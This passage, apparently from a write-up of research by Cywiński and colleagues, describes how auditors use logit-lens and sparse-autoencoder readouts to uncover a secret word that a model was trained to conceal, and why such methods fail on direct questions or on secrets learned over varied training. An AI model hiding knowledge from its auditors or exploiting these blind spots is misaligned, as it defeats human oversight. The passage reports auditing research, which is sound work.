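Methods based on activations helped less. The researchers gave the auditor either the top tokens from the logit lens or the most active features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. These readouts usually improved the auditor's guesses on ordinary requests, where the model was using its secret, while the same readouts from the original model mostly didn't. The improvement was smaller on direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations contain little information about it. Almost nothing worked on direct questions about the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English token, but asking for the word in another language helped.

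In an earlier draft of the study, the activation methods looked much better at finding the secret word. That draft's model was trained almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which constantly biased its activations towards it. The advantage shrank when the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation. A goal learned over long and varied training may be even more spread out, and Cywiński and colleagues expect such secrets to be harder for their methods to find.
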